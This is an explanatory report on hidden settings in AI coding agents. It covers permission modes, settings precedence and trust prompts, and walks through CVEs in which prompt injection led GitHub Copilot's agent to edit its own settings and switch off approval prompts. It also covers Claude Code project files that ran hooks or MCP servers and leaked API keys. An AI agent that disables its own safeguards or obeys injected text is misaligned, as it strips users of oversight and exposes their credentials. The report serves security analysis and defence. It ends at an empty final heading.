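# Hidden settings in AI coding agents: security and oversight risks

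## How coding agents are configured, and what makes a setting hidden

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Earlier coding assistants suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, whereas an agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a bug, and returns a finished change for review. Most of these products appeared in 2025. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 15 and 20% of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub adopted coding agents to some extent that year.

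A coding agent running on a programmer's own machine can normally open the same files, use the same credentials and reach the same networks as the programmer. Configuration options determine what the agent may do there and when it must ask first. Some of these options are hard to find, so a person can believe that an agent will ask before running a command when the settings in effect let it run the command without asking.

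### What happens in one session

When a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the program runs a loop that Robbes and colleagues divide into four steps. First, it sends the request to a language model. Second, it searches the model's reply for a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to use a named function, such as reading a file or running a shell command. Third, if the tool is sensitive, the program may show the user an approval prompt, which asks about that particular action. Fourth, it runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when a reply indicates that the task is complete.

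A coding agent's model reads and changes files only through the harness, the software and configuration that determine which instructions, tools and permissions the model gets. A line in an instruction file telling the model not to publish code will influence what the model tries to do, but it won't block an attempt. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* likewise states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. In Manual mode, where the user reviews actions, file reads need no approval, but most shell commands and file edits do. Other modes require fewer approvals, and sessions on several subscription plans normally start in one of them. Users and administrators can adjust these requirements with deny, ask and allow rules, which Claude Code checks in that order, applying the first match.

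Approval prompts matter most when the model has been misled. In a prompt injection, an agent wrongly treats text in a file, web page or message as instructions, and the approval prompt may be a person's last chance to notice. In headless mode, the agent runs without a person present, for example in an automated build, and whoever set up the run has already made every decision about permissions, knowingly or not.

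### Where the settings live

*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) compares five tools and identifies eight ways to configure them through files in a repository, the shared folder that holds a project's code and history. No tool had all eight. The most common by far is the context file, a plain-text briefing that the harness gives the model at the start of each session. Context files shape behaviour, but the options that grant or withhold permission are mostly set elsewhere, and several of them leave no trace in a repository.

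A flag is an option that a user types when starting a program from the command line. Anthropic's *CLI reference* lists about eighty for Claude Code. One of them, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, turns off approval prompts for the session, with a few exceptions. An environment variable is a named value, set outside a program, that the program reads when it runs. It can come from a recent command, a start-up script that someone wrote years ago and forgot, or a build server's configuration. Environment variables can select the model that Claude Code uses, redirect Claude Code's network requests, and switch functions on or off.

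Settings files last longer than a session. Claude Code reads a user file, which applies to all of one person's projects on a machine, and a shared project file, which applies to anyone who opens that project with the agent. A third file holds one person's private exceptions for one project. When a user answers an approval prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the answer in this third file as an allow rule. Organisations can add managed settings, which an administrator deploys and users cannot override.

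A permission mode is a named rule for which actions an agent may take without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six for Claude Code:

| Mode | What runs without an approval prompt |
| :-- | :-- |
| Manual (`default`) | Reads only |
| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands |
| `plan` | Reads, plus some commands that a second model approves |
| `auto` | Everything, with a second model checking actions in the background |
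| `dontAsk` | Only tools that someone approved beforehand |
| `bypassPermissions` | Everything |

Deny rules still apply in `bypassPermissions` mode, and a few actions, such as deleting critical folders, still need approval. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

Hooks and MCP servers bring other programs into the session. A hook is a command that runs automatically at a set point, such as just before each tool call. In Claude Code, a hook that runs before a tool call can refuse the call, force an approval prompt or skip the prompt, but it cannot override a deny or ask rule. An MCP server is a separate program that gives an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic released in November 2024. An agent might use one to query a database or control a web browser. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436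 agent tools in which the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

A feature flag is a switch that turns a function on or off, and is unrelated to command-line flags. The vendor sets it either when building the program or later from its own servers. In the second case, the user's machine fetches a value that none of its users chose.

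### How the settings combine

With so many sources, two of them will sooner or later disagree. Precedence is the order that settles which one wins, and the effective configuration is what remains after the program has combined them all. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* gives this order for Claude Code, strongest first:

| Rank | Source | Whom it affects |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 1 | Managed settings | Everyone to whom the organisation deploys them |
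| 2 | Settings passed with the `--settings` flag | One session |
| 3 | Project local file | One person in one project |
| 4 | Shared project file | Everyone working in the project |
| 5 | User file | One person in every project |

A shared project file therefore overrides the user's general preferences. The user can restore a preference in the project's local file, but has to know that the shared file has overridden it.

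Environment variables have no rank in this table. If a user sets a variable in the shell, the program that takes typed commands, and a settings file sets the same variable to something else, Claude Code uses the value from the file. But many behaviours have both a variable and a separate settings key, and Anthropic's *Environment variables* warns that which of the two Claude Code reads first differs from key to key. For example, the variable `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` overrides the `model` key in any file, while `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_MODEL` applies only when no file sets that key. The order also varies for flags. The `--model` flag overrides its matching variable, but the variable for the model's effort level overrides `--effort`.

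When several settings files contain lists of allow rules, Claude Code generally merges them, so a file can add permissions but can't remove those added by another. To take a permission away, someone has to write a deny or ask rule.

### Five ways a setting can be hidden

In this report, a hidden setting is an option that changes what an agent does or is allowed to do, and that a user or auditor is unlikely to see. The term doesn't imply that anyone meant to conceal the setting, and many hidden settings are documented in public manuals. A setting can be hidden for five reasons, and more than one may apply.

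The most obvious reason a setting is hidden is that the program's help and documentation leave it out. Anthropic's *CLI reference* includes a warning that `claude --help` does not list every flag, so a flag can be missing from the help text but appear in the online manual. Other options appear in neither. Users lose little from an undocumented option that nobody ever turns on, but they cannot consent to one that is already on. Administrators cannot easily forbid an undocumented option, because a policy has to name what it forbids. An outside auditor cannot assume that a function missing from the manual is also missing from the program, and can only check by examining the program itself.

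A documented option can also take effect without any sign on the screen. Claude Code's `/status` command lists the settings files it loaded but, as Anthropic notes, not which file supplied each key. For permissions, a separate `/permissions` screen shows each rule with the file it came from. If a user or project settings file contains a stray comma, an interactive session opens with an error message, but a headless run skips the broken file without showing that message and continues without any restrictions the file contained. An administrator who had read the file and seen the right rules in it would have no reason to suspect this. Nor would an auditor who received a copy afterwards, unless a log of the run came with it. The program also sometimes misreads a value. Before version 2.1.211, for example, Claude Code could silently set a timeout written as `1e6`, meaning one million, to 1.

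Some settings arrive with a repository. Teams commit a shared project file to give everyone who copies the repository the same permissions, hooks and plugins, but a person who copies it may never look in the folder that holds the file. Claude Code's main safeguard is a trust prompt, which appears once, when a user first opens a folder, and asks whether the user trusts its contents. Allow rules and most environment variables from the shared file take effect only after the user answers, while deny and ask rules apply at once. Administrators can miss these settings because they look in the wrong place. The detector that *Detecting Shadow AI* evaluates searches for MCP servers in the configuration files of each user's profile, so it misses any server that a project declares in its own folder. For once, an outside auditor is better placed than the user or the administrator, at least with public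 code, because anyone can read the file and its history.

When a coding agent fetches settings from its vendor, an auditor cannot determine its behaviour from the version and local files alone. Claude Code turns some functions on through feature flags that it downloads from Anthropic, and some of those functions can be missing in the first session after an installation or upgrade because the values have not yet arrived. Two machines with the same version and identical files can therefore behave differently, and one machine's behaviour can change from day to day. To the user, a function seems to appear or disappear for no reason. An administrator who requires everyone to use one approved version controls which program they run, but not all of its behaviour. An auditor's test result holds for the flag values in force during the test, which the auditor may be unable to record.

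The last cause is interaction between settings, which can hide the combined result even when every setting is visible. A user who turns off telemetry, the usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic, also stops the download of feature flags, and so loses functions with no obvious link to privacy, such as controlling a session from another device. The mode a session starts in also depends on a combination of flags, files, the user's subscription and fetched switches. These interactions mostly surprise users. For administrators, the most important interaction is the merging of allow rules, because users' own rules add to the organisation's unless a managed setting forbids it. An auditor who wants the effective configuration of a past session needs every source as it was at the time, including the shell's variables and the program's version, and some of those sources disappear when the session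 ends.

### What a CVE and a vendor advisory establish

Much of the public record on risky settings consists of CVEs, which are uniquely numbered entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An organisation authorised to assign the numbers, often the product's vendor, briefly describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. The vendor may also issue an advisory, which usually names the version with the fix and may credit the person who found the flaw.

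Together these documents are good evidence that a flaw existed in particular versions and that the vendor, if it wrote them, accepts this. They seldom show whether anyone exploited the flaw, how many people had the relevant setting on, or who knew about it before publication. The severity score that often comes with them measures potential damage, not actual damage. Advisories also tend to describe the mechanism only briefly, partly because detail helps attackers.

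*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3,171 public repositories, separates three layers: a declaration exists in a file, a particular tool interprets it in a particular way, and a real deployment uses it. A repository file is evidence of the first layer. A CVE is mainly evidence of the second, since it records that certain versions behaved unsafely. Evidence of the third requires records from the machines concerned, which outsiders rarely get.

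CVEs cover faults, so an undocumented function that works as its maker intended, or a default that the vendor changes on purpose, does not normally get one, however much it alters what an agent may do. A tool may have few CVEs because it is well made or because it has had little scrutiny.

### Why so much of the evidence concerns Claude Code

That caution applies especially to comparisons between tools. The public evidence is richest for Claude Code. Anthropic documents its settings at great length, a leak in March 2026 exposed its source code, and researchers have studied its configuration files in unusual detail. Of the 2,853 repositories with agent configuration that Galster and colleagues found, 1,297 used Claude Code, and its users employed the widest range of mechanisms. With more material available and more people examining it, one would expect more findings about Claude Code, and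 they do not show that it is the worst tool.

Counts of configuration files are a poor guide even to how much people use each product. Galster and colleagues could attribute only four repositories to Codex, but when Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub in October 2025 for a wider set of traces, including branch names and labels, they found about 4.4 million matches for Codex and 3.0 million for Claude Code. When Galster and colleagues checked, GitHub Copilot users configured project settings and MCP servers through GitHub's website, so their repositories had no files of either kind to count.

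## GitHub Copilot's experimental auto-approve setting (CVE-2025-53773)

GitHub Copilot's agent mode runs in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a free code editor from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. In 2025, security researchers found that a prompt injection could get the agent to turn off its own approval prompts, using an experimental setting that Microsoft had shipped in the ordinary version of the editor. Microsoft published the flaw on 12 August 2025 as CVE-2025-53773, rated high severity (7.8 out of 10).

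### The setting

By default, VS Code asks the user for approval before the agent uses a sensitive tool. The setting `chat.tools.autoApprove`, experimental since version 1.99, removed that check for every tool, including the one that runs shell commands.

Microsoft had documented the setting publicly. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025), GitHub's chief executive at the time, Thomas Dohmke, recommended it on social media that June to a user who was tired of clicking "Continue". Dohmke pointed to the documentation, where Microsoft warned that users would lose the chance to cancel destructive actions. Microsoft suggested using the setting only in remote environments, separate from the user's own system, and cautioned that some of those hold credentials too.

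Microsoft later observed that people were turning on the auto-approve setting without thinking hard enough about the consequences. Some believed they needed it to use a narrower function that approves only certain shell commands, but that function never required it.

### What the CVE record covers

The official CVE record, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence as a command injection that lets an attacker execute code on the user's machine. In a command injection, a program fails to keep outside data separate from the commands it runs. The description doesn't mention the auto-approve setting or the file that held it. Readers have to follow a link to a researcher's article to learn about either.

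The record also lists only one affected product, Visual Studio 2022, from version 17.14.0 up to the fix in 17.14.12. Visual Studio is a different program from VS Code, the editor in which Dohmke had recommended the setting. An administrator who compared installed software with the record would find outdated copies of Visual Studio but would get no warning about VS Code.

In its advisory of the same title, Microsoft credits Johann Rehberger, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk with finding the vulnerability. It explains that "remote" refers to the attacker's location, since the code itself runs locally, and that the user has to do something to trigger the attack. Microsoft knew of no exploitation when it published the advisory and thought exploitation less likely. A day later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as "total". These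 early assessments can't rule out later attacks.

### An agent that could edit its own settings

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, which The Stack attributes to GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin, explains the vulnerability more fully. VS Code keeps a project's settings in a file inside the project folder, and the agent could edit that file just as it edited code. The editor saved each change to disk before showing the user a choice between "keep" and "undo", so clicking "keep" did nothing. Because VS Code reloads configuration files when they change, a new setting could take effect before the user had reviewed it.

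Microsoft had designed the editing tool to save changes immediately so that an agent could work through several files step by step. This is mostly harmless for ordinary code, since a user can undo a bad edit before running the program. But the editor applies changes to a settings file at once.

A control is weak if the system it restricts can change it. A spending limit, for example, does little if the employee can raise it and the employer sees the change only after the money is spent. In Copilot's case, a model misled by injected text could remove the approval prompts with an edit that itself needed no approval.

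Two conditions had to hold together:

- VS Code had a little-known setting that turned off every approval prompt.
- The agent could change that setting without the user's approval.

The agent's freedom to edit configuration was a more serious fault than the auto-approve setting itself. If the agent had been unable to edit configuration, the setting would have endangered mainly the people who chose to turn it on. Without the setting, the agent couldn't have turned off approvals in one step, but the editor would still have been unsafe. Stepankin found that, without using auto-approve, a misled agent could also edit the configuration of MCP servers, which VS Code can start by running a command, and so cause a program to run before he could respond.

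VS Code's trust prompt lets a user open an unfamiliar folder in a restricted mode that disables the Copilot chat extension. This protects people who don't need the agent, but anyone who wants its help has to leave restricted mode, and vendors and researchers disagree about what a user accepts by doing so. The malicious text can also come from outside the folder. In Stepankin's tests, it was in a public issue (a note on a project's GitHub page) that he had asked the agent to read.

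### Which condition the fix removed

In VS Code, Microsoft removed the second condition and kept the first. According to the release notes, Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent must now ask before it edits certain sensitive files. By default, these include files in common system folders, files outside the project, and "dotfiles", which have names that begin with a dot and often hold configuration.

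The August release came out on 11 September, a month after the CVE. When Stepankin wrote his account, VS Code had stopped the agent from editing files outside the project, but the new confirmation for configuration files was available only in Insiders, the nightly test build. Rehberger had announced a patch on 12 August. It is unclear whether that patch also fixed the vulnerability in the regular version of VS Code in some other way, because Microsoft's advisory lists the fixed version of Visual Studio but does not describe what changed.

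Microsoft kept the auto-approve setting in the September release but added what the release notes call a "deservedly scary-looking" warning, which appears the first time someone tries to use it. Microsoft also renamed the setting `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` and chose not to carry over old values, so anyone who wanted to keep using it had to turn it on again. This should also have disabled any copy of the old setting that a misled agent had written into a project. An auditor who finds the old name in a settings file can therefore conclude little without knowing which version of the editor read the file.

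The setting has since become easier to turn on. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that users could switch global auto-approval on and off with a short chat command. It advised them to combine it with terminal sandboxing, which limits what the agent's shell commands can reach.

### Gaps in the new guard

The guard on sensitive files soon needed repairs of its own. In November 2025 Microsoft published four further vulnerabilities in Copilot and VS Code, of which at least three concerned this guard:

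| CVE | Published | Severity | Fixed in |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| CVE-2025-62453 | 11 November 2025 | 5.0 (medium) | VS Code 1.105.0 |
| CVE-2025-62449 | 11 November 2025 | 6.8 (medium) | Copilot Chat 0.32.5 |
| CVE-2025-62222 | 11 November 2025 | High | Copilot Chat 0.32.5 |
| CVE-2025-64660 | 20 November 2025 | 8.0 (high) | VS Code 1.106.2 |

CVE-2025-62453 affected the editor itself. According to Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker with access to a repository could leave a malicious file there and wait for someone to ask Copilot to review it. Version 1.105.0, the release after the one that introduced the guard, fixed the flaw. For CVE-2025-62449, Microsoft (2025) reported that the same protections failed in the Copilot Chat extension because of a path traversal flaw, which lets a file path lead outside the folder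 it should stay in. Microsoft knew of no exploitation of either flaw when it disclosed them.

GitHub's advisory for CVE-2025-62222, *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), most closely resembles the original case. It cites the project's settings file as an example of a file that a misled agent could still edit without the usual check. The fix made the guard treat newly created files like modified ones, which suggests that the first version checked changes to an existing settings file but not the creation of a new one.

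INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces a description that mentions only "improper access control". Marzuk, one of the original finders, wrote in a post included on Intruder's vulnerability-tracking page, *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), that he had bypassed the August fix and that CVE-2025-64660 was the repair. If so, Microsoft took more than three months to close the original problem, and nobody could have worked that out from the official descriptions alone. A further path traversal flaw followed in June 2026, but the notice in stack.watch's *Microsoft Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) does not identify the protection that failed.

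This kind of guard depends on a list of sensitive files and on recognising every way of reaching them, so an attacker needs only one way that its designers overlooked. The list is also partly defined by a setting, `chat.tools.edits.autoApprove`, so the guard has to protect the file that contains that setting. It is safer to store the decision about automatic approval somewhere the agent cannot write. Organisations can already control the narrower setting for shell commands through device management, which administrators use to configure staff computers, and GitHub's account mentions policies that disallow agent mode altogether.

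The problem extends beyond Copilot. In November 2026, *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reported that malicious web pages could get coding agents to disable their own safeguards. However, *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this for only one of the five tools involved, Cursor, whose makers had fixed the flaw on 1 October.

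### What "experimental" tells a user

An older edition of Visual Studio Code's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code settings reference* marks some features as experimental and invites readers to try them and send feedback. A user can reasonably conclude that such a feature is unfinished and that Microsoft wants opinions on it. The label doesn't indicate how much harm the feature could do. The reference applies it to a hint that appears when someone types a line of ordinary words into the editor, and auto-approve, which removed every approval prompt, had the same label.

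The "experimental" label also doesn't show whether a feature is on by default. Auto-approve was off until someone enabled it, but experimental support for AGENTS.md context files, introduced in the September 2025 release, was on by default. Both features were in the ordinary release, so avoiding the Insiders build was not enough to avoid experimental features. A company that approves "the stable version" of an editor therefore also approves its experimental settings, unless it restricts them separately.

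Microsoft published the missing information about risk in the documentation for agent mode, but a user who followed a tip on social media might never look there. The warning added in September 2025 showed it to people when they tried to use the setting, so it is a better safeguard than the label, although it only helps when someone is there to read it.

### Why GitHub keeps approval prompts and lets users turn them off

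Stepankin calls confirmation for sensitive tools the primary defence against both prompt injection and the model's own errors. In his tests, injected text could make GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models in mid-2025, do something quite different from what the user had requested. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the most resistant, but he could still trick it reliably. He also found two ways to make the agent send a GitHub access token to an outside website without asking the user, even with auto-approve off. In one, a faulty check treated an outside address as a site on VS Code's trusted list, so the agent could fetch it without confirmation. In the other, the agent used a built-in browser that needed no approval for any site. The VS Code team responded to both by adding a confirmation.

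GitHub's case for fewer prompts is that asking about every tool call would be "tedious", in Stepankin's word. VS Code therefore lets the agent read files in the project without asking, but it always asks about tools from MCP servers. The user in Dohmke's exchange was clicking "Continue" so often that he wanted the editor to do it for him. Prompts give little protection to a person who approves everything without reading it.

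Turning off approval prompts is easiest to defend when the agent runs in an isolated container or disposable virtual machine. A bad command can then damage only what is inside, though an agent with credentials can still misuse them elsewhere. GitHub recommends this isolation but leaves users to set it up.

Microsoft also offers a narrower feature, which some users had confused with global auto-approval. It lets a user approve particular shell commands in advance, such as the one that runs a project's tests. The user gets fewer confirmation prompts and can still see in the VS Code chat which rule allowed each command. Stepankin expects that better models may eventually need fewer confirmations, but when he wrote, he thought people still had to watch the agent closely.

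## Claude Code's project settings and the limits of the trust prompt

To exploit Copilot's auto-approve setting, an attacker had to mislead the model into editing a settings file. Claude Code's project settings let an attacker skip that step. The settings file comes with the repository, so a stranger may have written it, and the harness acts on it without involving the model. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), researchers at the security company Check Point, describe three such flaws, which they reported to Anthropic between July and October 2025.

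Anyone who can add files to a repository can add a malicious settings file. An outsider might include one alongside useful code in a pull request (a proposed change to a project). An attacker might also publish an attractive tool or tutorial and wait for people to copy it, or take over an employee's account and alter a company's internal code. Donenfeld and Vanunu argue that reviewers seldom examine such files closely because they think of configuration as information about a project, not as something that runs.

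Anthropic had fixed all three flaws by the time the researchers published their account on 25 February 2026:

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Fixed version | Public record |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Hooks ran with no warning of their own | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 1.0.87 | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6, 29 August 2025 |
| A project could approve its own MCP servers | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 1.0.111 | CVE-2025-59536, 3 October 2025 |
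| A project could redirect traffic and obtain the user's API key | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 2.0.65 | CVE-2026-21852, 21 January 2026 |

The Check Point article covers three flaws, but its title lists only two CVE numbers, so it is easy to assign one of them to the hooks flaw by mistake. That flaw has a security advisory but no CVE number.

### Hooks that ran after a vague question

Anthropic had recently added hooks to Claude Code when Donenfeld and Vanunu began their work. Teams can use them to format code after every edit or to block changes to production files. Teams rely on hooks because they run regardless of what the model decides, but a hook in a shared project file runs that way for everyone who opens the project.

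To test what a stranger's hook could do, Donenfeld and Vanunu wrote one that opened the calculator, which security researchers often use as a harmless stand-in for a malicious program, when a session started. Claude Code first showed its trust prompt, "Do you trust the files in this folder?", with a note that it might execute files "with your permission". They expected a second prompt before anything ran, because Claude Code asks for approval when the model wants to run a shell command. When they chose "Yes, proceed", the calculator opened immediately without an approval prompt, and the session looked normal afterwards.

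Nothing ran before the researchers answered the trust prompt. The fault was that the prompt didn't explain what they were agreeing to. Anthropic accepted this, writing in its advisory that the old warning "did not properly document" what answering yes would allow. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reproduces the advisory with a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

Anthropic's remedy was a clearer warning, but hooks still ran without further confirmation once a user had trusted the folder. Anthropic told the researchers that it planned to add finer controls in the following months. The advisory does not mention hooks, so an administrator who read it would learn that trusting a folder could run code, but not which setting to look for.

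### MCP servers that the project approved for itself

Some MCP servers are programs that Claude Code starts on the user's own machine by running a command. A project can supply that command in a file named `.mcp.json`. By the time Donenfeld and Vanunu examined these servers, Anthropic had improved the trust prompt in response to their first report, and the prompt now warned that commands in this file might run. They thought the new wording would deter many people, so they looked for a way to run the command without the user's consent.

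They found two settings in Anthropic's public documentation. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves every server that a project defines, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves only the servers listed in it. Both save team members from approving the same database or GitHub connection on each machine. But a project's own settings file could contain either setting, so one repository could both define a server and approve it.

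When the researchers started Claude Code in such a repository, the calculator opened over the trust prompt before they had answered it. A user who read the improved warning and decided to leave would have been too late to stop the calculator from opening.

Anthropic fixed this in 19 days. Claude Code now waits for the user's approval before it starts a project's servers, even if the project's settings approve them. *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 and attributes it to a bug in the trust prompt. Like the advisory on hooks, it doesn't mention the settings involved. *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), MITRE's entry in the CVE catalogue, noted no exploitation on the day of publication.

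### An API key sent before the user could answer

The environment variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` holds the address to which Claude Code sends model requests. Organisations can use it to route them through their own gateway. A project's settings file could also set it.

Donenfeld and Vanunu first used the variable to pass Claude Code's traffic through a program that recorded it. They noticed that Claude Code had sent several requests before they could respond to the trust prompt. These requests seemed to contain the names of files in the repository and recent notes on changes to the code. Each also carried the researchers' full API key, the secret that identifies an Anthropic account and lets anyone who has it run up charges on that account.

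An attacker could therefore put a different address in a repository's settings file and collect the key of anyone who started Claude Code there. The user would see an ordinary trust prompt, but by the time they refused it, Claude Code would already have sent the key. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* gives a slightly different order of events, in which Claude Code sent the requests before the prompt appeared.

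The researchers then examined what an attacker could do with a stolen key. Anthropic's API customers can group their keys into workspaces, and every key in a workspace gives access to the same stored files. With one key, an attacker could delete a team's files or add new ones. Anthropic's service normally blocks downloads of files that users have uploaded, but Donenfeld and Vanunu found a way around this and recovered an exact copy of one. This flaw could expose the work of colleagues who had never opened the malicious repository, whereas the MCP flaw had endangered one developer's machine.

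Anthropic took two months to fix the flaw. Claude Code now sends nothing over the network until the user has accepted the trust prompt. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) again noted no exploitation on the day of publication, though it classed the attack as automatable.

Other researchers found that a project could bypass the trust prompt without using Claude Code's settings. In November 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) described a flaw on machines that had Yarn, a program for installing JavaScript packages. Claude Code checked Yarn's version number before the user had answered the prompt, and this check could cause Yarn to run code from the project's configuration. Banning Claude Code settings from repositories would not have prevented this.

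### How the trust prompt lost its warning

After these repairs, the remaining dispute was about what a user agrees to by accepting the trust prompt. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI, found that a repository could still define an MCP server and approve it through its own settings file (*TrustFall*, 7 May 2026). Claude Code no longer started the server before the user answered the prompt, but once the user accepted, it started the server immediately without asking again.

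The prompt had changed in the meantime. Before version 2.1, it warned that `.mcp.json` could execute code and offered three choices: trust everything, trust the folder with its MCP servers off, or refuse. Utevsky tested version 2.1.129, in which the prompt asked "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and said Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It did not mention MCP servers, and users could no longer trust a project while keeping its servers off. "Yes, I trust this folder" was already highlighted, so pressing Enter accepted it.

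Adversa AI objects particularly to the word "here" in the trust prompt. An MCP server of this kind is an ordinary program with all the user's privileges, so it can read passwords, cloud credentials and other projects anywhere on the machine, not just files in the folder the prompt asks about.

The company then compared four command-line agents. All of them started a project's MCP servers once the user had accepted the trust prompt, and all of them highlighted the accepting option by default, but their prompts gave different amounts of information:

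| Tool | Prompt mentions MCP servers | Prompt lists each server |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Google's Gemini CLI shows that a trust prompt can name the servers. The table doesn't show how Google, Cursor or GitHub would respond to Adversa AI's complaint, because Adversa AI made the comparison after Anthropic's reply and chose not to report to each vendor separately. In its view, one can disclose a vulnerability to a vendor "but not a convention".

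Anthropic's security team declined the TrustFall report. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic treats the trust prompt as the security boundary for a project's configuration and considers accepting it to be consent to everything in that configuration. The 2025 MCP flaw crossed the boundary because code ran before the user answered the prompt. In TrustFall, the code ran afterwards, which Anthropic considers intended behaviour.

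### The case for a single boundary

After opening a software project, a programmer normally installs the packages it needs, builds it and runs its tests, and each of those steps can execute commands that the project's authors wrote. A coding agent takes the same steps for the programmer. If the authors are malicious, asking the user separately about MCP servers blocks only one of the ways they can run commands. On this view, the user is really deciding whether to run a stranger's code at all, and it is better to ask that once, at the start.

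A single boundary also gives everyone a clear test for bugs. If anything from the project takes effect before the user accepts the trust prompt, that is a bug and the vendor has to fix it, as Anthropic did with the MCP servers and the API key. Without such a rule, it is hard to say what counts as a vulnerability. Hooks are meant to run commands without asking, and some settings are meant to approve a team's usual tools in advance. If a security team treated every harmful use of these features as a flaw, it would have to remove them or add more prompts.

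More prompts could make people less careful. Adversa AI itself observes that developers click through the similar trust prompt in VS Code dozens of times a week, and they might approve a second or third prompt just as automatically. Extra prompts would also remove much of the benefit for teams that share their configuration so that each member can skip the setup.

Microsoft took a similar position on Copilot. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how a file name in a project could act as a prompt injection, because Copilot Chat sent file names to the model. Tenable, a security company, reported this to Microsoft in August 2025. Microsoft replied on 3 October that the behaviour matched the intended design of "workspace trust", VS Code's name for its trust prompt, and was not a vulnerability. Tenable expected no fix, though Microsoft said later that month that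 it was passing the findings to its engineers.

Microsoft's case was stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because Tenable's method didn't always work and some of the resulting actions still needed the user's approval. Tenable answers that people may approve actions quickly without understanding them. Microsoft had accepted Copilot's auto-approve flaw as a vulnerability in the same year, but with that flaw the injected text could remove the approval prompts altogether.

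### The case for informed consent

Adversa AI argues that the trust prompt does not tell people what they are allowing when they press Enter. Someone asked to trust a folder will reasonably think about the code in it, and may not realize that a program is about to start with access to every other folder. Adversa AI does not contest Anthropic's right to draw the trust boundary where it does.

Public documentation does little to close this gap. Most people install a tool and accept its defaults, and even someone who came across the name `enableAllProjectMcpServers` could take it for a convenience. Documentation also mainly helps the person who chooses a setting. In these cases that person is the repository's author, and the user who bears the risk may not know the setting exists.

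Anthropic's handling of the hooks case supports the researchers. There, too, code ran only after the user accepted the prompt, and the documentation described hooks. Anthropic still published a high-severity advisory because its warning had been unclear. It then wrote a better warning, but later replaced it with one that leaves out MCP servers. The cases differ somewhat, since the 2025 prompt suggested that Claude Code would ask permission before running files and the 2026 prompt does not. But if an inadequate explanation could be a vulnerability in 2025, Anthropic can't settle the matter just by saying that everything after the user accepts the prompt is working as designed.

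Adversa AI also points to an inconsistency in how version 2.1.129 handled two project settings. If a project file asked for `bypassPermissions`, the mode that runs everything without approval, Claude Code showed a second warning in red, with "No, exit" as the default answer. It showed no such warning if a project file approved its own MCP servers. Adversa AI considers the MCP setting more dangerous. That is debatable in terms of reach, because either setting can expose everything the user has access to. The clearer difference is that an MCP server starts without the model doing anything, whereas `bypassPermissions` does harm only if the model takes a harmful action. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence on one of them, not a sign that the other lacks a boundary.

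The trust prompt also depends on people judging correctly which projects to trust, and attackers try to mislead them. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites Microsoft's account of a campaign known as Contagious Interview, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to copy and trust malicious projects. VS Code then ran a task that the project defined. In another case, three malicious packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project. These examples show that attackers use the mechanism, but not how many victims there have been.

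Documentation can show that Anthropic meant Claude Code to behave this way, but not that a particular user agreed to it. On that narrower point, the researchers have the better argument. However, the vendors are right that a fuller prompt would not make an untrustworthy project safe to open. Datadog Security Labs, which is as critical of trust prompts as Adversa AI, advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

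Because Anthropic declined the report, anyone checking a machine for TrustFall has no fixed version to look for. The server starts before the conversation does, and Adversa AI warns that a clean Claude Code log does not prove that nothing ran. It recommends replacing any credentials that past sessions on untrusted repositories could have accessed.

Adversa AI wants Anthropic to ignore these approvals when they come from a file inside the project, and to ask about each new server separately, with refusal as the default. Administrators can already turn off automatic approval of project servers in managed settings, and people working alone can do the same by placing a managed settings file on their own machine. A user's ordinary settings offer less protection because a malicious repository can override them, even by including the local file meant for one person's private exceptions.

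### When nobody is there to answer

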